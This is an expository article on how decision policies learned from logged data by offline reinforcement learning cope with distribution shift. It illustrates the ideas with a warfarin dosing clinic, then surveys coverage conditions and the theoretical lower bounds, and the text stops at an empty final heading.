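# Robustness to distribution shift of decision policies learned from logged data

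## Logged data, policies and two ways deployment can differ

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state. Logged data is a fixed record of states, actions, rewards and what followed, collected before learning started. Offline reinforcement learning aims to learn a policy with high total reward from logged data alone. The behaviour policy is the human or machine policy that produced the data. The target policy is the one that somebody wants to evaluate or deploy. Once deployed, it may face states that differ from the recorded ones, and its robustness to distribution shift is how well it maintains its performance when they do.

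The approach is appealing because it requires no experiments. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of medicine, where a partially trained policy cannot be allowed to treat patients but treatment histories already exist. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, add that the environment in such applications includes patients, students and customers, and that people are difficult to simulate accurately. However, the learner cannot try an action and observe the result. The learned policy may therefore encounter combinations of state and action that the data represents poorly, which *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) lists as a key challenge of the field.

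### A dosing clinic as a Markov decision process

One example is warfarin, which doctors prescribe to slow blood clotting and prevent strokes. They monitor its effect with a blood test, the International Normalized Ratio (INR). The patient risks a clot if the INR is too low and bleeding if it is too high. At each visit a clinician reads the INR and decides whether to change the weekly dose. *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning* (Petch, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) learns a dosing policy from the records of 22,502 patients in three clinical trials and checks it against the records of 5,730 patients in a fourth.

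The standard model for such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$ for the next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, a distribution $d_0$ of starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. In the main model of Petch and colleagues the state holds current and earlier INR values and doses. There are seven actions, from a cut of more than 20% to a raise of more than 20%, and each day with an INR between 2.0 and 3.0 earns a reward of 1. "Markov" means that the current state and action contain everything relevant to the next state. If last month's INR matters, it has to be part of the state. (Because visits come at irregular intervals, Petch and colleagues used a variant, the semi-Markov decision process, in which an action can last for several days.)

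The return is the total reward over an episode, here one patient's course of treatment, with later rewards discounted. A policy $\pi$ has the expected return

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Q-values at neighbouring steps have to agree with each other, and the Bellman equation expresses that agreement:

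$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot\mid s,a),\; a' \sim \pi(\cdot\mid s')}\left[Q^\pi(s',a')\right].$$

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads.

A small clinic with invented numbers serves as an example. Each patient's INR is low, in range or high. Every patient arrives with a low INR, returns for a second visit and then takes a final blood test, so the clinician makes two decisions per patient. A decision earns a reward of 1 if the next test is in range. When the INR is low, the clinician can raise the dose a little or a lot.

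| Action at a low INR | Next test low | Next test in range | Next test high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small raise | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Large raise | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The target policy makes a large raise when the INR is low, no change when it is in range and a large cut when it is high. Suppose that at the second visit these actions bring the last test into range with probability 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5 respectively. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the Bellman equation gives for the first visit

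$$Q^\pi(\text{low, small raise}) = 0.6 + 0.9\,(0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.9) = 1.302,$$

$$Q^\pi(\text{low, large raise}) = 0.6 + 0.9\,(0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5) = 1.275.$$

The small raise is slightly better, because it never produces a high INR.

A real learner does not know the probabilities, so many algorithms go through the logged transitions one by one. Each transition consists of a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$, and the algorithm uses it to move the estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$. Estimating a Q-value from the reward received plus the current estimate for the next state is called bootstrapping. The reward and the next state come from the record, but $a'$ is the action that the target policy would take in $s'$, and clinicians may never have taken it there.

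### Occupancy, and the patients missing from the records

Occupancy is how often a policy visits each pair of state and action. In the usual discounted form, which Jiang and Xie write as

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr\nolimits_\pi[s_t = s,\, a_t = a],$$

early visits count for more than late ones and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the total equal to 1. The transition probabilities belong to the environment and stay the same whichever policy is in use, but the occupancy depends on both.

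Suppose the small clinic has records of 1,000 patients. At the first visit, its cautious clinicians made a small raise for 980 of them and a large raise for 20. Since 30% of large raises end in a high INR, about six patients had a high INR at the second visit, and the clinicians made a small cut for all six. The target policy then makes a large raise for each of the next 1,000 patients. About 300 of them will have a high INR at the second visit, fifty times as many as before, and the policy will order a large cut for each. The records contain no large cuts at a high INR. The policy's different action at the first visit has therefore led to patients at the second visit for whom the logged data offers almost no guidance.

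Errors in estimated values also affect earlier decisions. The true value of a large cut at a high INR is 0.5, but the learner must estimate it from other cases. If the estimate is 0.8, bootstrapping carries the error back to the first visit, where the estimated value of the large raise becomes $0.6 + 0.9\,(0.06 + 0.54 + 0.24) = 1.356$. That exceeds 1.302, so the large raise now looks like the better choice. This happens even if the twenty recorded large raises give the learner exactly the right transition probabilities.

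Coverage is the degree to which logged data contains the states and actions that a policy would visit. It depends on the policy, so the same 1,000 records cover a policy of small raises well and the target policy badly. Theorists measure it with ratios of occupancies. Overlap is the condition that the behaviour policy gives positive probability to every action the target policy may take. The clinic's data barely satisfies overlap at the first visit, where clinicians sometimes made a large raise. Overlap fails at a high INR if the six small cuts reflect a fixed habit. Because overlap is a yes-or-no condition, data can satisfy it everywhere and still contain too few cases to learn much from. Where the stakes are low, operators can ensure overlap by choosing a small share of actions at random, which Jiang and Xie describe as a frequent practice in one-step decision systems. A clinic can hardly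 do this with large dose changes.

The wrong guess of 0.8 is an extrapolation error, which is an error in the estimated value of states and actions that are rare in the data or missing from it. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) named the problem in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* and explained why it is worse offline. A learner that can still act in the environment will try the action it overrates, get a worse result than it estimated and lower its estimate, but a learner limited to logged data can't make that correction. The errors also don't average out, because a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick overrated ones.

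### The contrast with supervised prediction

Supervised learning, the most familiar kind of machine learning, fits a model to examples with known answers. A hospital might use it to predict the dose at which a new patient will eventually settle. This is difficult because stable doses vary roughly ten-fold across patients, according to *Beyond Mean Absolute Error*, an analysis of such dosing models. The hospital can easily measure how well a model does, though, by setting some patients aside, comparing their predicted doses with their actual ones and taking the average error.

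Jiang and Xie start from this. For a yes-or-no classifier, the error rate on $n$ independent fresh cases is within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the true error rate with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 10,000 cases and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 1.4 percentage points, however complicated the classifier is. The guarantee requires the fresh cases to come from the same distribution as the cases the model will meet in use. This is often a fair assumption because the model's predictions don't affect its later inputs. For example, a wrong prediction for one patient doesn't change which patient arrives next.

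A policy chooses its inputs, or at least influences them, as the 300 patients with a high INR show. Testing on held-out clinic records would not have revealed the problem, because those records come from the same cautious clinicians. Levine and colleagues describe the task as answering "what if" questions, since a policy must act differently from the recorded decisions to do better than them, and the record contains only the outcomes of what people did. Whether a model is a predictor or a policy depends more on how people use it than on its algorithm, so a dose predictor becomes a policy when the clinic starts prescribing the doses it predicts. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, point out that organisations often use predictions as interventions, which changes the data they collect afterwards.

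Yin and colleagues also distinguish policy learning from off-policy evaluation, which are easily confused. Policy learning searches for a policy with a high return. Off-policy evaluation estimates a target policy's return from data that another policy produced, e.g. when a doctor wants to know how a treatment plan written by hand would have worked. The same gaps in the data cause problems for both tasks.

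### Policy-induced shift and environment shift

So far the clinic itself has not changed. Its patients, its drug and its target range are the same before and after deployment, and all the trouble comes from the new policy acting differently from the old one. The world may also change. The probability of a whole course of treatment $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$ shows where each kind of change enters:

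$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Policy-induced shift is the difference between the logged data and deployment that arises because the target policy acts differently from the behaviour policy. Only $\pi$ changes. Environment shift is a change between logging and deployment in the dynamics ($T$), the population ($d_0$), the rewards, or the way states become observations.

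The warfarin study is an example of policy-induced shift. When the INR was below 1.5, clinicians in the trials raised the dose by more than 20% in 36% of cases, while the policy learned by Petch and colleagues recommends such a raise in 63%. The gap is moderate for a single decision, and the data contains many large raises, but the gap grows over several visits. If those percentages applied independently at each visit, a patient whose INR stayed below 1.5 for three visits in a row would be about five times as likely to get three large raises under the learned policy. These recommendations were computed at recorded visits in a retrospective study, so the effect on patients actually dosed this way can only be inferred.

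Environment shift would occur if the same policy moved to a clinic for patients with replaced heart valves. The four trials it was learned from all excluded patients with mechanical valves and aimed at an INR of 2.0 to 3.0. In the randomised trial *Efficacy, Safety, and Cost-Effectiveness of “Internet + Pharmacy Care”*, the target for patients with valve replacement was 1.7 to 2.5. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Approaches for Predicting Warfarin Discharge Dose* describes a reinforcement learning study of 10,408 valve-surgery patients in China with a target of 1.8 to 2.5. An INR of 2.8 receives the full reward in the atrial fibrillation data but none in the valve clinic. A policy that leaves the dose unchanged at 2.8, which is correct in its training data, would keep the valve patients above their target range. The rewards and the population would both differ from the training data, and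 the response to the drug may differ too.

The two kinds of shift need different remedies. More records from the old clinic, with more varied doses, would improve coverage and reduce the harm from policy-induced shift, but they would not address the valve patients' target range. A policy that copied the old clinicians perfectly would cause no policy-induced shift and still fail in the valve clinic. The two kinds of shift can also compound each other. If the new patients respond more strongly to each dose, even familiar doses will lead to INR values that the records lack.

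Researchers use the term "distributional shift" in different ways. Levine and colleagues use it mainly for changes that the new policy causes. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) find the term used for several different comparisons and reserve it for a change in one of five mechanisms that generate the data: the starting states, the observations, the implementation of the policy, the dynamics and the rewards. In a clinic, the corresponding changes might be a new group of referrals, a different INR device, doses rounded to the available tablets, an interacting drug and a new target range. By this paper's definition, a gap between an offline dataset and a learned policy is a consequence of learning, not a distributional shift. A claim that a method is "robust to distribution shift" therefore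 means little unless the reader knows which change its developers tested.

Much of the literature studies only policy-induced shift. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, 2023) notes that well-known work on offline reinforcement learning implicitly assumes that the data come from the deployment environment. It treats mismatches between policies and between environments as separate sources of difficulty. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) still describes generalisation to unseen environments as under-theorised in the offline setting. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes limited data coverage of an unchanged environment from a change in the environment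 after data collection, and observes that much of the field's progress has come on benchmarks with fixed conditions.

Some work does address the other half of the problem. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, study a setting in which each episode has a fixed context, such as a type of patient, and the policy trains on some contexts and then faces others. They take it as known that current offline methods generalise poorly in this setting. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) treats environment shift and coverage as separate quantities and analyses how they together determine when old data is still informative about a new environment.

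### From data to policy, and the evidence on the result

There are three main ways to learn a policy from logged data. Behaviour cloning learns to predict the logged action from the state, without using rewards. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the rewards, usually by estimating Q-values, to improve on the behaviour policy. It often adds a form of pessimism, choosing actions by a low estimate of their value that is lowered most where data is scarce. A learner can also fit a model of the environment to the data and search for a good policy inside that model, but the policy may learn to exploit the model's errors, as *Domain Generalization for Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains.

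Researchers have used several kinds of evidence to assess whether the resulting policy will perform well after deployment. Theorists prove how much data and what coverage suffice, or cannot suffice, for every MDP that meets their assumptions, but the proofs don't establish whether a given clinic meets those assumptions. Controlled experiments help explain why a policy fails, since the experimenter can vary the data and hold the algorithm fixed, or the reverse. Benchmark comparisons rank methods on shared tasks, mostly in the environment that generated the data. Assessing robustness to environment shift requires tests in changed environments. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library and benchmark, tests policies in 44 configurations of altered conditions. These tests only measure how a policy performs under the changes that the testers included.

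Evaluation on past records estimates what a target policy would have achieved for real patients without treating any of them, but only as far as the recorded actions overlap with the policy's own. Trials in real use are the only evidence in which people observe the states that the policy itself brings about and whatever else has changed since logging. Such evidence is scarce for warfarin dosing. *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy*, a systematic review of 14 studies, classed 78.6% of them as retrospective and found that only three reported any safety outcome.

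## Mathematical results on how much coverage the data must have

The small clinic wants to estimate its target policy's return from its 1,000 records before the policy treats anybody. Theorists have shown how the amount of data this requires depends on the method, on which states and actions the records contain, and on the kinds of functions the learner uses to represent values.

### Importance sampling

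The simplest method is importance sampling. The clinic averages the recorded returns but gives more weight to the courses of treatment that the target policy would produce more often than the clinicians did. Write $b$ for the behaviour policy and $H$ for the horizon, the number of decisions in an episode. The weight of a course of treatment $\tau$ is its probability under $\pi$ divided by its probability under $b$. Both probabilities contain the same starting distribution and the same transition probabilities, so these cancel and only the action probabilities remain:

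$$w(\tau) = \frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_b(\tau)} = \prod_{t=0}^{H-1} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The clinic therefore doesn't need to know how patients respond to doses. If $G(\tau)$ is the discounted return of $\tau$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_b[w(\tau)\,G(\tau)] = \sum_\tau p_b(\tau)\,\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_b(\tau)}\,G(\tau) = \sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau) = J(\pi),$$

so the weighted average is unbiased, i.e. correct on average over repeated datasets. The argument needs overlap, because a course of treatment that the target policy can produce and the clinicians never would is missing from the first sum. Suppose the clinicians never make a large cut at a high INR but overlap holds everywhere else. The missing courses contribute $0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.135$ to the true return of 1.275, and the estimate settles at 1.14 however many records the clinic collects.

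Overlap alone does not make the estimate accurate. Suppose no single ratio of action probabilities exceeds $C_A$. The weight can then be as large as $C_A^H$, and Jiang and Xie derive that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C_A^{H}\,\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of episodes, $V_{\max} = R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ is the largest possible return for rewards of at most $R_{\max}$, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. This has the same form as the guarantee for a classifier's error rate, except for the factor $C_A^H$. When $H = 1$ the factor is harmless, and companies do use importance sampling in one-step decision systems. With 20 decisions, a ratio of 1.05 per step gives a factor of 2.7 and a ratio of 1.5 gives 3,325. The method is therefore practical over long horizons only for target policies that stay very close to the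 behaviour policy. (Weighted and doubly robust variants reduce the error but not its general dependence on the horizon.)

Jiang and Xie use a simple MDP to show that this is a weakness of the method and not of the data. The MDP has two actions and one state, which always leads back to itself. The behaviour policy picks an action uniformly at random, and the target policy always picks the first. If episodes last 20 steps, a logged episode has a nonzero weight only if the behaviour policy picked the first action every time. This has a probability of one in $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$, and the episode's weight is then 1,048,576. With 100,000 logged episodes, there is about a 91% chance that none of them matches the target policy, which makes the estimated return zero. If exactly one matches, the estimate is about ten times that episode's return.

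Yet the 100,000 episodes contain about a million uses of the first action. Suppose this action earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, so the undiscounted return is 12. Averaging the million recorded rewards and multiplying by 20 gives that return with a standard error of about 0.01. The first action has an occupancy of 1 under the target policy and a frequency of one half in the data, so the ratio is only 2. Importance sampling treats every sequence of actions as a separate case, whereas averaging pools the rewards from all the sequences, which is possible because they pass through the same state.

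### The Bellman error identity and the concentrability coefficient

Estimating Q-values extends this advantage to larger problems. Let $f$ be any estimate of $Q^\pi$, and write $f(s,\pi)$ for its average over the actions that $\pi$ would take in $s$. The Bellman operator $\mathcal{T}^\pi$ turns $f$ into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation:

$$(\mathcal{T}^\pi f)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}[f(s',\pi)].$$

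The difference $f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f$ is the Bellman error. It measures how far the estimate at one step disagrees with the estimates at the next, and it is zero everywhere when $f = Q^\pi$. If $J_f(\pi)$ is the return that $f$ predicts from the starting states, then

$$J_f(\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[f(s,a) - (\mathcal{T}^\pi f)(s,a)\big].$$

The error in the estimated return equals the average Bellman error under the target policy's occupancy, divided by $1-\gamma$. This quantity can be written as a sum over time steps, where step $t$ contributes $\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(s_t,a_t) - r_t - \gamma f(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})]$ and $f$ is the estimated action-value function. The last term of each step cancels the first term of the next, leaving the expected value of $f$ at the start minus the expected discounted rewards, which is the error in the estimated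 return.

In the clinic example, the learner wrongly guessed that a large cut at a high INR was worth 0.8 instead of 0.5. Its other estimates agreed with each other, so the only Bellman error is 0.3 at that pair. The target policy's occupancy of the pair is $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.027$. The identity gives $0.027 \times 0.3 / 0.1 = 0.081$, which is the difference between the estimated 1.356 and the true 1.275.

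A learner can't measure Bellman errors under $d^\pi$, because nobody has followed the target policy yet. It can only make them small on average over the data. Let $d^D(s,a)$ be the frequency of each pair in the data. The concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}.$$

No pair counts for more than $C_\pi$ times as much under the target policy as it does in the data, so the average squared error can't grow by more than that factor either. Hence

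$$|J_f(\pi) - J(\pi)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big[(f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f)^2\big]} \le \frac{\sqrt{C_\pi}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[(f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f)^2\big]}.$$

Suppose the learner picks $f$ from a finite set $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate functions, using $n$ independent transitions. Under conditions on $\mathcal{F}$ that are explained below, Jiang and Xie bound the last square root and obtain

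$$|J_f(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi \ln(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The amount of data needed for a given accuracy no longer grows exponentially with the horizon. It depends on the horizon only through powers of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and it grows in proportion to $C_\pi$, which is 2 in the one-state example.

The improvement depends on different histories leading to the same states, which hardly happens in the small clinic. Suppose one of the six patients with a high INR had received a large cut. The pair of a high INR and a large cut would then appear in one record in 1,000 at the second visit. The target policy would produce it for 300 patients in 1,000, a ratio of 300. The importance weight is also 300 (50 for the large raise times 6 for the large cut), because only a large raise leads to a high INR.

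Choosing a policy requires more coverage than evaluating one. A learner may pick any policy whose value it overestimates, so the basic guarantee replaces $C_\pi$ with the largest coefficient over all candidate policies. Jiang and Xie note that this maximum is at least $|\mathcal{A}|^H$ for any dataset, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, if the environment branches like a tree and each sequence of actions leads to its own state. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, gives Go as an example. Almost every position is reachable under some policy, and even uniform data would have a coefficient that grows with the number of positions. The next section covers pessimistic methods, which need good coverage of only one good policy.

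### Weaker requirements for linear features

The coefficient $C_\pi$ is infinite as soon as the target policy uses one action that the data lacks. That is too strict if the learner can generalise from similar actions. Suppose $f(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\theta$, where $\phi(s,a)$ is a known vector of $d$ features and $\theta$ is a vector of coefficients to be learned. If the Bellman errors are also linear in the features, the data only has to cover the directions in feature space that matter. Let $\Sigma_D$ and $\Sigma_\pi$ be the averages of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the data and over the target policy's occupancy. Jiang and Xie show that the bound still holds if either of these quantities replaces $C_\pi$:

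$$C_\pi^{\text{sq}} = \max_{u} \frac{u^\top \Sigma_\pi u}{u^\top \Sigma_D u}, \qquad C_\pi^{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\phi]^\top\, \Sigma_D^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\phi].$$

The first compares the data with the policy in every direction $u$. The second uses only the policy's average feature vector, because the identity above involves an average error, in which positive and negative errors may cancel.

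For example, let the features be a constant 1 and the dose change $x$, measured in steps. The records contain one-step cuts and raises ($x = -1$ and $x = 1$) equally often, and the target policy makes two-step cuts and raises equally often. The records contain none of the policy's actions, so $C_\pi$ is infinite. However, $\Sigma_D$ is the identity matrix and $\Sigma_\pi$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, which gives $C_\pi^{\text{sq}} = 4$. The policy's average feature vector is $(1, 0)$, which gives $C_\pi^{\text{avg}} = 1$. An error in the slope changes the estimated values of two-step raises and two-step cuts by equal amounts in opposite directions, so it cancels in the average.

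This depends heavily on linearity. If a straight line through the effects of one-step changes doesn't predict the effects of two-step changes, neither number is meaningful. A small $C_\pi^{\text{avg}}$ guarantees only that the estimated return is accurate. The estimated values of individual actions may still be wrong, which matters if the clinic wants to use them to choose between doses.

### Realizability and Bellman completeness

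The bounds above also require realizability, which means that the set $\mathcal{F}$ contains the function the learner is looking for, here $Q^\pi$. In supervised learning, realizability is sufficient when the set of candidates is limited and there is enough representative data. Value estimation usually also needs Bellman completeness, which means that $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ belongs to $\mathcal{F}$ for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$.

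Bootstrapping creates a new prediction problem at every round. Fitted Q-evaluation starts from some $f_0$ and, in each round $k$, uses regression to fit $f_k$ to the targets $r + \gamma f_{k-1}(s',\pi)$ over all logged transitions. The ideal solution in that round is $\mathcal{T}^\pi f_{k-1}$, not $Q^\pi$. If $\mathcal{F}$ doesn't contain $\mathcal{T}^\pi f_{k-1}$, the regression returns the nearest function in $\mathcal{F}$, and the error carries into the next round's targets.

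Jiang and Xie cite a result that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published in 1996: the procedure can diverge with infinite data, exact optimisation and a realizable linear class with a single feature. A two-state example shows how. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to itself, there is one action, and every reward is zero. The feature is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so the estimated values are $\theta$ and $2\theta$, and $\theta = 0$ is exactly right. Let the data contain both states equally often. Both states lead to state 2, so both regression targets are $2\gamma\theta$, and the least-squares solution is

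$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \frac{1 \cdot 2\gamma\theta + 2 \cdot 2\gamma\theta}{1^2 + 2^2} = \frac{6}{5}\,\gamma\theta.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, each round multiplies the estimate by 1.08, so an initial $\theta$ of 1 grows to about 2,200 after 100 rounds. Coverage is excellent, with a concentrability coefficient of only 1.8 for episodes that start in state 1. Completeness fails because the ideal answer has the same value in both states, while every function in the class gives state 2 twice the value of state 1. The mismatch between data and policy is also part of the cause, since if the data followed the policy's own occupancy (10% state 1 and 90% state 2), the multiplier would be 0.92 and the estimate would shrink to zero.

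Minimising the Bellman error directly avoids the repeated regressions, but estimating it from single transitions introduces a bias. With one recorded next state, the squared difference between $f(s,a)$ and $r + \gamma f(s',\pi)$ is, on average, the squared Bellman error plus the variance of the target. That variance depends on $f$, so minimising the squared difference favours functions that are wrong but vary little between possible next states. Two independent next states from the same state and action would remove the bias, but obtaining them takes a simulator, since a clinic, for example, can't repeat the same visit with the same patient. The standard correction estimates the variance with a second set of functions and subtracts it. This second set must contain $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ for every $f$, so the method still requires completeness. The bound with $C_\pi$ applies to this corrected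 method.

Completeness is an awkward assumption in practice because adding functions to $\mathcal{F}$ can destroy it, since the class must also contain $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ for each new function $f$. Adding functions does preserve realizability, but an analyst can't rely on a richer class to fix a lack of completeness the way they can use a richer model in supervised learning when the current one is too simple. Completeness does hold in some structured environments, such as linear MDPs, where the transition probabilities and rewards are linear in the known features.

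### Lower bounds despite broad coverage

Several lower bounds show that better coverage cannot, in general, make up for a lack of completeness. They apply to every algorithm, unlike the divergence example, which concerns only one.

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, assume that the Q-values of every policy are linear in $d$ known features. They also assume the best possible feature coverage, meaning that the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_D$ is $1/d$, the largest possible value when feature vectors have length at most 1. Even so, some environments require on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples to evaluate a policy.

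Their construction has $H$ levels and two actions. Each level has $m = d/2$ ordinary states and one special state, and the data contains only the ordinary ones. The first action in an ordinary state leads to the special state of the next level. The feature vectors of the ordinary states under this action are $m$ perpendicular unit vectors, and the feature vector of the special state is their sum divided by $\sqrt{m}$. All ordinary states on a level have the same value $v$ under the first action, so the special state has value $\sqrt{m}\,v$, because values are linear in the features. An ordinary state one level earlier has this same value under the first action. Values therefore grow by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$ per level, counting back from the end.

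The only informative rewards in the data come at the last level, where they are $+1$ or $-1$ with an average of either 0 or $m^{-H/2}$. The return from the first special state is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. With 20 features and 10 levels, the learner must distinguish an average reward of 0 from one of 0.00001, which takes about ten billion samples, although the environment has only 110 states. Least-squares estimation remains unbiased, but its variance is exponential in the horizon. The same assumptions make the problem easy when there is only one level, so the difficulty comes entirely from the sequence of decisions. Wang and colleagues also show that the difficulty disappears under completeness, or when the data is so close to the target policy that the product of the amplification factors is small.

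The special states are absent from the data, so the concentrability coefficient in this construction is infinite. Requiring concentrability instead of feature coverage would still not be enough, even together with realizability. Chen and Jiang conjectured this in 2019, and Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*. Their environments have two actions, a coefficient of at most 16 for every policy, and a class of two candidate functions that contains the Q-values of every policy. Any algorithm still needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, and the number of states can be arbitrarily large.

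Only the first decision matters in these environments. Action 1 leads to a known, moderate reward. Action 2 leads to a random member of a hidden group among a very large number of intermediate states. Members of the group go on to a good outcome X or a worthless outcome Y. No policy can reach the other intermediate states, which lead to Y or to an outcome Z, but the data contains all intermediate states equally often. The data never contains the reward of Z, which is set so that every intermediate state has the same value. The learner has to tell two versions apart:

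| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states in the hidden group | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Probability of X from a state in the group | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability of Z from a state outside it | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of X among all logged outcomes | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share of Z among all logged outcomes | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Better first action | 1 | 2 |

The logged outcomes have the same proportions in both versions. The learner could detect the difference only from repeated observations of the same intermediate state, which are rare when there are very many states. The value functions don't help because they are the same for all intermediate states. Foster and colleagues call the cause over-coverage, meaning that the data include states no policy can reach. Without those states, the learner could estimate the probability of X directly from the records. More varied data can make the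 problem harder when the learner can't tell which records are relevant.

Real logs come from people or machines acting in the environment, so they contain only reachable states. The same paper therefore has a second theorem for data produced by a mixture of policies. In this setting, the number of samples must still grow with the number of states, or exponentially in either the coefficient or the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$. The argument needs random transitions. In deterministic environments, concentrability and realizability are sufficient, because the variance that interferes with minimising Bellman errors directly is zero.

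### Whole trajectories

These lower bounds treat the data as separate transitions, but a clinic's records are usually trajectories, i.e. complete sequences of states, actions and rewards for each patient. Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024) proved in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* that with whole trajectories, a learner can find a near-optimal policy from a number of episodes that is polynomial in the relevant quantities and doesn't depend on the number of states. The result assumes that the Q-values of every policy are linear in known features and that the coefficient is bounded for every policy.

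The learner skips states in which the choice of action barely matters. Without such states, an environment with linear Q-values for every policy would be a linear MDP, and would thus satisfy completeness. To skip them, the learner follows the logged trajectory and adds up the rewards until it reaches a state where the choice matters. Little is lost, because any action would have done about as well in the skipped states. Separate transitions would not be enough for this, because they don't show what happened after the next state.

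Whole trajectories don't help under every assumption. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) considers policy evaluation when the function class contains the Q-values of the target policy but not those of other policies. If no candidate function distinguishes two states and each state appears at most once in the data, the learner can do no better than to merge them. The relevant coverage coefficient is then that of the merged environment, which can be exponential in the horizon $H$ even when the original coefficient grows only as $H^3$. Having whole trajectories does not change this in the worst case.

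The 2024 result covered policy learning but not evaluation, and its learner had no efficient implementation. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, 2025) extends the result to evaluation, provided that the learner knows the behaviour policy's action probabilities. *Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability* (Zheng, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for policy learning. The algorithm works backwards from the last decision and solves one convex regression per step. Where the estimated values of the actions differ clearly relative to their uncertainty, it replaces the rest of the recorded return with a cautious estimate. Elsewhere it keeps using the recorded rewards.

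The table compares the main combinations of assumptions. In it, $C$ bounds the coefficient over all policies, and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error in the return when each reward is between 0 and 1. The polynomial rates omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Functions in the class | Coverage | Records | Task | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-values of every policy, linear | Features only | Transitions | Evaluation | Exponential in $H$ (Wang and colleagues) |
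| Q-values of every policy | All policies | Transitions | Learning | Grows with the number of states (Foster and colleagues) |
| Q-values of the target policy | Target policy | Trajectories | Evaluation | Exponential in $H$ (Jia and colleagues) |
| Q-values of every policy, linear | All policies | Trajectories, known behaviour policy | Evaluation | $C^5H^7d^3/\varepsilon^2$ (Tkachuk and colleagues, 2025) |
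| Q-values of every policy, linear | All policies | Trajectories | Learning | $CH^7d^2/\varepsilon^2$ (Zheng) |
| Bellman-complete class | All policies | Transitions | Learning | Polynomial (Jiang and Xie) |

Every positive result in the table for policy learning assumes coverage of all policies. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that with coverage of the optimal policy alone, even completeness is not enough for methods that approximate only the optimal Q-values.

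### Using the theorems without knowing the coefficient

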